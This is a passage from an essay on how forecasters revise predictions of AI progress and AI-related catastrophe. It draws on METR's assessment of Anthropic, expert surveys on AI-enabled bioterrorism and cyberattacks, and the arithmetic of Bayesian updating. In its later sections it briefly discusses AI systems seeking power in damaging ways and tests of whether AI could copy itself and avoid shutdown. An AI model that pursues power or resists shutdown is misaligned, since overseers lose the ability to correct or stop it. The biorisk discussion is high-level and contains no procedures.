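In August the group described its dates as only slightly earlier, although Kokotajlo's median had moved by about seven months. Its new evidence included surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated their own coding speed-up at 1.25 times and, seven months later, at four times. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that the group felt "somewhat more confident" in its forecasts, but that confidence lasted less than three months.

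Drift can explain only part of the moves in 2025. If Kokotajlo had given AGI a 10% chance of arriving that year, a year without it would have pushed his median back by perhaps six months, but he moved it back by two to three years. In 2026 drift would have pushed his dates later, so his move to earlier dates understates how much his view changed.

Kokotajlo moved his forecast later three times and then earlier three times, counting the move before publication and the one in November. In four of the five pairs of successive moves, both moves went in the same direction. If the directions were random, at least four pairs would match 19% of the time, so this is only a hint of slow updating. Lifland's moves add little evidence because they went in the same directions at about the same times, for some of the same reasons.

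### METR's report on Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, prompted the largest revision. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They also held about fifteen interviews with staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free access to its models.

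METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2×; 1.3× or 3× would not surprise it |
| Growth in AECI since October 2025 | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8×) |
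| The same, under other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9× |
| The same, with all developers' models included | 1.4× |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration came from AI's help with research, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress within twelve months, but it was not confident about this because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it got more detailed information.

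Outsiders can check little of this. METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's researchers found much of the removed evidence open to several interpretations, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that they also had some internal disagreements.

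A reader therefore has to treat the unseen evidence as an expert's opinion with wide uncertainty. That opinion is still useful, because someone who looks only at public releases could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise kept the same pace. Zvi notes that the unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend.

### The revision of November 10

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues published an update subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". They wanted to publish quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted any would undermine the main conclusions. They all now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks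 would arrive before 2028.

They gave METR's report as the biggest single reason. If the pace doubled and 80% of that was due to AI, then AI sped up the work by about 1.7 times (2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74). Their August model had given that less than a 4% chance. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched it, they got their earliest date, February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the date moved later, because this implied slower growth in between. They considered possible explanations for the model's failure but reached no firm conclusion.

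In August, Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030, which puts its chance by the end of 2027 at a little under 20%. The superhuman researcher is a harder milestone, so its chance must have been lower. The move to more than 50% therefore multiplies the odds by at least four. To justify that, the new evidence would have to be at least four times as likely if the milestone arrives by the end of 2027 as if it doesn't.

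The other calculation treats METR's figure as a noisy measurement. Suppose the August model's median speed-up for November was 1.3×, with a 4% chance of 1.7× or more, and that METR's 1.7× is typically off by a factor of about 1.3. Combining the two in doublings, weighted by their uncertainty, gives about 1.4×. Keeping only the simulations that match 1.7× would treat the measurement as exact. But the model gave METR's result so little chance that it deserves less trust than this calculation gives it, so a reasonable estimate is between 1.4× and 1.7×.

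### Other forecasters' revisions

*'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. A move by a separate group makes it less likely that the AI Futures Project's revision came from a quirk of its model. But if both groups moved because of the same METR report, the two revisions are little more evidence than one.

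LEAP's panel had revised before the report appeared. Its superforecasters caught up with its experts between 2025 and spring 2026, so they must have revised more than the experts did. A change in a panel's median doesn't always mean that forecasters changed their minds, because people join and leave.

A chart one forecaster made in April 2026 avoids this problem by following individuals. It includes people who had given at least two dates for AGI and some indication of their uncertainty. In 2023 and 2024, most of them moved their dates earlier. In 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, the superforecaster Peter Wildeford, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the Metaculus community moved theirs later, and only Todd moved earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier.

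The chart is rough because definitions of AGI differ between people, and sometimes between two forecasts by the same person, and because its author rounded the dates of the forecasts and guessed some of the ranges. Even so, the reversals count against the simple view that forecasters have moved gradually towards earlier dates for years. People moved together within each period, which suggests that they were reacting to the same few events. Some of the moves to later dates in 2025 are drift. The rest are harder to defend, since benchmark results and revenue that year were mostly above forecast.

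### Catching up or overreacting

Zvi thinks many of the November revisions corrected an earlier failure to update. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid internal progress for months, and he asks what people had expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to show. He had already made his large updates and made only minor ones in November. Anthropic's own estimate of at least 1.5× had also been public for six weeks.

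METR's companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), supports him on the timing. METR considers it plausible that the company's models of mid-July had already crossed its early warning threshold, although it agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. So forecasters could have revised their forecasts in September, or even in August. Companies have reasons to exaggerate their progress, and METR's review was the first outside check. That was a reason to give the companies' claims less weight, but not to ignore them until the review came out.

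By Todd's count, almost everyone whose forecasts were scored expected slower progress than occurred, which also supports the view that people were catching up. But some large updates can still be too big. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at a little below 50%, and he thinks some people went too far by treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome rather than a possibility. He advises people to prepare both for upheaval in 2027 and for a 2029 that looks mostly normal.

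Zvi and the AI Futures Project both treat faster progress on well-specified tasks as evidence that a superhuman researcher is close. Sceptics of an intelligence explosion reject this inference. According to Mother Jones, one wrote that METR's report "is missing too much". Cotra, who takes the risk of a runaway loop very seriously, agreed that the debate badly needs more and better concrete evidence. Naam objects that forecasters rely on tasks that a machine can mark right or wrong, which leaves out the messiness of real work. On this view, faster progress on such tasks would be almost as likely whether or not a superhuman researcher is close, so it should hardly change the odds.

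The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much benchmark progress reveals about research ability, and only partly about how fast to update. The next few revisions should help show which side is right. If forecasters are still catching up, their dates will keep getting earlier. If they overreacted, their dates will get later by more than drift explains. Someone who expects either should revise now, because under the rule a rational forecaster can't believe that their next update will probably go one way.

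If the superhuman researcher hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, that won't settle the argument either. Suppose one forecaster gave it a 55% chance of arriving by then and another gave it 10%. The odds that the first forecaster has the better model should halve if it doesn't arrive (0.45 against 0.90) and rise 5.5-fold if it does.

### A procedure for revising

The forecaster should fix the review dates in advance, for example once a quarter. In April, the AI Futures Project tentatively planned quarterly updates, but other work delayed the second one until the middle of August. At each review, the forecaster should first roll the old forecast forward to the present, then judge what the evidence since the last review adds. The invented forecaster who gave the milestone a 57% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 might publish 52% after a quiet 2027. The rolled-forward figure was 46%, so the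 evidence moved the forecast 6 points towards faster progress, even though the published figure fell.

Reviewing more often does little harm to accuracy, but it can make a forecast look erratic. If each published probability contains an independent error of about 3 points, every revision adds an average of 2 × 0.03² = 0.0018 to the forecast's movement (the sum of its squared changes). Weekly revisions add 0.094 in a year, more than half the movement we should expect over the whole life of a forecast that starts at 20%, while quarterly ones add 0.007. At either frequency, the error adds only 0.0009 to the expected Brier score. Leaving a forecast at 20% when the evidence supports 50% adds 0.09, a hundred times as much.

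Important news can't always wait for the next quarter, so the forecaster also needs triggers for revising early, written down before the news arrives. Useful triggers include an outcome outside the forecast's 80% range, a new METR measurement more than one doubling from the expected figure, and a change in an input such as computing power. The triggers have to cover slow progress as well as fast, because a model that beats expectations makes headlines and a disappointing quarter usually doesn't. Someone who revises only on headlines will revise mostly towards faster progress.

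For each trigger, the forecaster can write down the probability they would move to after each possible result, as in the example of 35% after a high score and 15% after a low one. The average of these probabilities, weighted by how likely each result is, should equal the current probability. If it doesn't, at least one of the numbers is wrong. A forecaster who did this before METR's report would have had to decide in October how to respond to a figure of 2× and to one of 1.2×.

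Every change gets a short, dated explanation of how much came from time passing, from new evidence, and from a change in method. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later, mostly because it had changed its model, and in April 2026 it moved them earlier, mostly because of new measurements. The explanation should also record when the evidence first became public, to show whether the forecaster is slow to respond, and the factor by which the evidence changed the odds. Anyone reading "odds multiplied by four because of METR" can then ask whether METR's report is that informative.

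Finally, after removing the drift, the forecaster checks for repeated moves in one direction. If each move is equally likely to go either way, three in a row happen by chance a quarter of the time, and five in a row about 6% of the time. After three, it is worth rereading the written reasons. If they cite the same trend each time, the forecaster has probably been reacting to one piece of news a little at a time, and should work out where the forecast would end up if the trend continued and move it there now. If each reason cites evidence that was new at the time, the run may be luck, and the forecast should stay where it is until the next review.

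## Revising forecasts of risk

A quarterly review needs new outcomes, and a forecast of catastrophe may not produce one for decades. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) reports that experts in a 2005 survey by the US senator Richard Lugar put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. No such attack caused mass casualties in that time, but insurgents in Iraq put chlorine in truck bombs in 2007, so the outcome depends on how you read the question. Even a clear "no" would have taught us little. The experts gave that outcome a 50% chance, and someone who had forecast a 5% chance of an attack would have given it 95%, so it would only have roughly halved the odds that the experts were the better forecasters.

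People also act on warnings. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos model to approved partners because it expected similar hacking abilities to spread soon, according to ITPro's *Security firms face doubling in incidents thanks to AI*. If attackers then do little damage, either the warning was wrong or the precaution worked, and we can't tell which by counting attacks.

A forecaster can prepare for this by writing down two forecasts, one assuming that nobody takes new precautions and one assuming that people take a specified precaution. Later, they score only the forecast whose assumption held and mark the other void.

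### Correcting one step at a time

A forecast of harm combines several claims, and usually only some of them have a record. The forecaster can split it into steps and correct the ones that can be scored:

annual risk = P(the capability exists) × P(someone tries to use it) × P(safeguards fail) × P(serious harm follows)

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Benchmarks and laboratory trials provide data on the capability step, and simulated attacks can test some safeguards. Estimates of how many people would try and what would happen if they got past the safeguards rest mostly on judgment.

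Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the chance that attackers using AI will cause a certain kind of catastrophe in 2028. They give a 35% chance that the necessary capability will exist by then. If it does, they see a 10% chance that someone will seriously try to use it that year, a 30% chance that the attempt will get past the safeguards, and a 20% chance that it will then cause a catastrophe. The last three probabilities multiply to 0.6%, and multiplying that by 35% gives a total of 0.21%. The forecaster has predicted past AI capabilities too late, and after shrinkage this record supports adding 1 to the log odds of their forecasts that a capability will exist by a given date.

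| What the invented forecaster changes | Capability exists | Later steps combined | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35% | 0.6% | 0.21% |
| The capability step, by +1 in log odds | 59% | 0.6% | 0.36% |
| The capability step, after a test shows the capability exists | 100% | 0.6% | 0.60% |
| All four steps, by +1 in log odds | 59% | 5.1% | 3.0% |

Correcting the capability forecast can't raise this total more than 2.9-fold, however late the forecast was, because a probability can't exceed 100%. The 14-fold increase in the last row comes from treating a record of underestimating AI as evidence about criminals' intentions and the quality of safeguards.

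The early arrival of a capability matters more when the forecast covers several years. If the capability arrives in 2026 instead of 2031, the world has five extra years of 0.6% annual risk, which adds about 3 percentage points to the total. Early arrival also leaves less time to build safeguards, so the forecaster might raise the chance that they fail from 30% to 45%. That would bring the annual risk to 0.9% once the capability exists. This second revision needs its own entry in the record, because the capability misses alone don't support it.

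The steps without a track record also keep the range wide. If the forecaster could easily be wrong by a factor of three on each of the last three steps, and the errors are unrelated, the product could easily be wrong by a factor of about seven. The range around the 0.6% estimate then runs from about 0.1% to 4%.

Righetti's model of bioterrorism by individuals or very small groups has the same problem. It multiplies the number of people with various levels of training by the share who could make a virus, the share who would avoid being stopped, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that an attempt would start an epidemic. A sixth input is the number of deaths. Righetti estimates today's annual risk at 0.15%. If AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped with planning, the risk would rise to about 1%, with a 90% range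 from 0.15% to 13%.

In that scenario, the number of people able to carry out an attack rises 11-fold but the risk only sevenfold. Most of the newly able people have only a bachelor's degree, and Righetti assumes they are about a fifth as likely to try as people with doctorates in laboratory biology. A trial can measure how many people AI enables to do the work, but there is almost no record for checking how likely they are to try.

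The same approach shows how much a capability surprise should change forecasts of AI itself causing a disaster. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated a 65% chance that advanced, goal-directed AI systems would be feasible by 2070, an 80% chance of strong incentives to build them, a 40% chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than dangerous ones, and a 65% chance that some would then seek power in highly damaging ways. These multiply to about 14%. Raising the chance of feasibility to 100% increases the product only to 21%.

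### The 2025 study of biological risk

Splitting a forecast also lets people decide in advance how to revise it. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. Of the experts, 78% had doctorates and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

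The median expert's forecast was 0.3%. The panel answered again under 13 assumptions about what AI could do. One was that AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems that arise in virology experiments. Under that assumption, the median expert's forecast rose to 1.5%, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that AI had already reached it by April 2025. Their forecasts were therefore more than five years too late.

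With a conditional forecast like this, forecasters work out the revision in advance. Anyone who accepted both of the median expert's numbers should have moved from 0.3% to 1.5% when the test result came out, without waiting for an epidemic or inventing a correction after the surprise. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the experts had assumed that AI would reach the mark in the first quarter of 2026, so it got there about a year earlier than the condition assumed.

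Today's forecast should equal the average of tomorrow's possible forecasts, which gives a quick check on such a pair of numbers. If a forecaster puts the risk at 1.5% if AI passes the test by early 2026 and at 0.3% overall, the implied chance of passing by then is at most 20%, because the risk if AI doesn't pass can't be below zero. That is consistent with expecting the capability after 2030. The check is exact only for one person's numbers, because a group's medians needn't follow this rule.

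### Should the experts' 1.5% be trusted?

The conditional number has no track record either, and there is reason to apply only part of it. An expert who imagined AI matching top virologists by 2026 may have pictured AI far exceeding expectations at everything, including practical laboratory help. If AI passes the test mainly because it is good at written questions, the risk should rise less.

The experts' answers also fit together poorly. They put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, slightly lower than the 1.5% they gave for a good score on a written test. The first would be a much greater change in what people can do, so at least one of those figures is probably wrong.

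The best evidence comes from a trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that tests AI in biology. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to do laboratory tasks related to reconstructing a virus, some with only the internet and some with AI models as well. Five people (6.6%) in the internet-only group completed all three core tasks, compared with four (5.2%) in the group that also had AI.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results. The median forecasts were that 12% of participants would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The forecast for the AI group was 22 points too high, whereas forecasts for the virology test had been too low. Virologists did worst, expecting 40% of the AI group to succeed, while superforecasters expected 16%. The differences between groups of forecasters may be noise.

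The forecasters predicted the AI capability would arrive later than it did, but they overestimated how much an AI's knowledge would help novices succeed. Raising the laboratory forecast because of the benchmark misses would have made it less accurate.

The forecasters in that survey gave a median risk of 0.3% for an outbreak in 2028, although AI had by then passed the virology test. The 0.3% and 1.5% figures aren't strictly comparable, because they came from different panels and the survey's question also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. Still, if 1.5% had been a good guide and the survey's panel had taken the test result into account, its forecast should have been several times higher. Some forecasters may have been relying on new safeguards or may not have known about the result.

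After seeing the trial, 65 of the forecasters answered again, and their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their median would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices with AI succeeded and 5% of those without it did. They expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. A trial result is a better condition for revising the forecast than a test score because it shows what people manage to do in a laboratory, which is closer to the harm.

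Other conditional forecasts also show large increases. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, respondents roughly tripled their estimate of the chance of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 if AI's ability to help build such worms became widely available. Righetti's increase was about sevenfold, and the median increase among 11 reviewers was sixfold. These forecasts only weakly support the biological study's fivefold increase, because Righetti also co-wrote the worm report and the Forecasting Research Institute helped run the survey of Righetti's reviewers.

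A reasonable response to the April 2025 result was to raise the forecast from 0.3% to about 0.7%, roughly halfway to 1.5% in log odds, and to lower it somewhat after the trial. The 1.5% still deserves some weight, because the trial tested novices using mid-2025 models, and newer models or people with some laboratory training could do better.

It may also help to use different forecasters for different steps, such as AI experts for the capability step and superforecasters for the laboratory step. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) prefers superforecasters' estimates of biological catastrophe to experts', partly because superforecasters had a better record on loosely related questions, though it calls the evidence scant. Superforecasters were also the most accurate about the Active Site trial, but their 2022 forecasts of AI benchmarks were less accurate than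 experts'. One trial is thin support for dividing the steps this way.

### Capability surprises and the risk of extinction

The XPT can't show directly how people revise their estimates of catastrophe after a surprise, because its participants stopped updating their forecasts in October 2022. But in a survey after the tournament, participants said how their estimates of human extinction from AI by 2100 would change if AGI arrived by 2070, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports the medians in an account written with Rose Hadshar.

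| Group | Extinction risk by 2100 | If AGI arrives by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.225% | 1% |
| Domain experts | 2% | 6% |

Learning that AGI would arrive by 2070 would have multiplied the superforecasters' risk estimate by a little over four and the experts' by three, leaving the two groups still a factor of six apart. The benchmark misses of the past few years are much weaker evidence, so by the participants' own estimates they justify a smaller increase.

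Track records on short-term questions can't yet settle that disagreement, because the Forecasting Research Institute found no link between accuracy on them and views on long-term risks. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 follow-up in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks looking for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would change their minds. The worried group ended with a median probability of 20% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptics with 0.12%. The answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to close only about 5% of that gap.

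Splitting the forecast into steps shows why progress on many AI capabilities was a weak test of the two groups' risk forecasts. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100, so even certainty about that step would raise either group's estimate of the risk by only about a tenth. They disagreed about whether AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. One of the strongest tests was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down.

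The speed of AI progress matters more to risk estimates for nearer dates. The XPT's superforecasters gave a 0.01% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, and a 2.13% chance by 2100. Someone who now expects very capable AI years earlier than they did in 2022 has good reason to raise the 2030 figure by a larger factor than the 2100 figure.

### Harms that came later and sooner than expected

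There is little evidence on how accurate forecasts of AI harm have been, and it is mixed. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, published a scenario of the next five years. It got a lot right, but the rise in AI-generated propaganda that it predicted "failed to materialize", according to Astral Codex Ten. That judgment dates from April 2025, so it covers the 2024 elections but not the 2026 US midterms. Effective propaganda may also go unnoticed, so this forecast is harder to score than one about a benchmark.

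AI systems could already write persuasive text by then, so the scenario's error was probably in a later step. People who wanted to spread propaganda may have had other cheap ways to write it, or may have struggled to get anyone to read it. Correcting the capability forecast would have made the risk forecast worse.

Cyberattacks have moved in the opposite direction. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) collects published reports of attacks in which someone states or credibly suspects that the attackers used AI.

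| Year | Reported attacks | Attacks in which AI did some of the attack work |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | – |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to November 17 | 177 | 79 |

At the rate so far in 2026, the year would bring about 200 reports, 2.5 times as many as 2025. Part of the rise must come from security firms and journalists looking harder for AI. Only 146 of the 289 cases have the strongest grade of evidence. But the share of cases in which AI did the attack work rose from none to 45% in two years, which is harder to explain by extra attention alone.

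Security companies' own figures mostly show attacks increasing. *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (Palmer, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike, which sells protection against such attacks, found that AI-enabled attacks had nearly doubled in a year. ITPro described a Reuters survey of 16 firms in which breaches had risen by 30% to 100%. However, Sophos and Huntress had seen no rise in incidents. Rapid7 counted 41% more incidents, but the number of severe attacks stayed level.

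Those firms' results apply to different steps. A rise in attacks means that more people are trying or that more attempts succeed. A steady number of severe attacks gives no reason yet to raise the estimated chance that an attack becomes a disaster. According to GovAI's *Threat Modeling*, a catastrophic attack on the US power grid would cause about 10,000 times as much disruption as any grid cyberattack so far. Forecasters can't estimate the probability of such an attack by extending a graph of ordinary incidents.

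It is hard to say how much sooner the cyberattacks came, because the available forecasts were mostly about direction. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that in 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was 95–100% confident that AI would make cybercrime more effective by 2027. A probability that high can hardly turn out too low. The miss was clearer on capability, where AI Digest respondents had underestimated scores on Cybench. Attackers needed only a computer to use that capability, while a novice in a laboratory still had to learn to work with cells.

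Forecasts of moderate harm will provide more outcomes to score than forecasts of extinction. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), LEAP's panel estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. Asking the same question about each of the next few years, and adding lower thresholds, would produce outcomes to score long before 2050.

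### What a period without harm can prove

A run of quiet years lowers the plausible risk by an amount that statisticians can calculate. Suppose there have been n independent trials, each with the same chance p of disaster, and no disaster has happened. The chance of that is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n.

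| Trials without an event | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 75% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |

People have used ChatGPT for four years without a known AI-enabled epidemic. If each year is one trial, this record alone can't rule out a 50% annual risk, although other evidence makes a risk that high absurd. It would take about 200 years without such an epidemic to rule out the biological study's figure of 1.5%. Ten such years would reduce the odds that the risk is 1.5% rather than 0.3% by only about a tenth.

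Counting attempts gives a larger n than counting years. If a safeguard has stopped 100 independent attempts to get past it, the upper bound on the chance that an attempt succeeds is about 3%. But 100 attempts that use the same trick may provide little more evidence than one, just as many correlated forecast errors count as only a few independent ones.

The rule also fails when conditions change, as they do with every new AI model. Suppose the 100 failed attempts came at 25 a year for four years, and attackers' chance of success on each attempt doubled every year because their tools improved. The same record is then consistent with a chance as high as 0.8% in the first year, 6% in the fourth and 12.5% in the coming year, which is four times the 3% that the simple rule gives. A record without disasters is good evidence about the models and safeguards of that period, and forecasters should discount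 it as soon as either changes.

### Keeping caution out of the forecast

Forecasters should publish the probability they believe and state separately how much protection they recommend. If someone who thinks the risk is 0.3% publishes 1% to be safe, a later reviewer will treat the extra as a real belief and may "correct" it as a bias. A government that adds its own allowance for uncertainty will count the caution twice.

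Forecasts should also be kept separate from the precautions companies take. Bengio and colleagues describe how, in 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released models with extra safeguards against misuse for weapons. The companies hadn't shown that the models were dangerous, but they couldn't rule it out. The safeguards were a safety margin, so they don't show that the companies think an attack is likely.

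A low probability can justify strong precautions without being exaggerated. Righetti estimates that the increase in risk from 0.15% to 1.0% a year amounts to about $100 billion of expected annual damage, so a safeguard costing $1 billion a year is worthwhile if it removes at least 1% of the increase. If the estimate is ten times too high, the safeguard has to remove 10%. The experts in the biological study thought that protection against misuse of AI models, together with compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, would cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. That would remove about nine-tenths of the increase above their 0.3% baseline, so acting would be justified even if the forecast were much too high.

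A planner may still want to prepare for a bad case, such as the 13% at the top of Righetti's range. The planner can include that figure in the plan, labelled as the 95th percentile, next to the central estimate of 1%. When a new trial or test changes one of the steps, the forecaster revises the probability, and the planner decides separately whether to change the margin.
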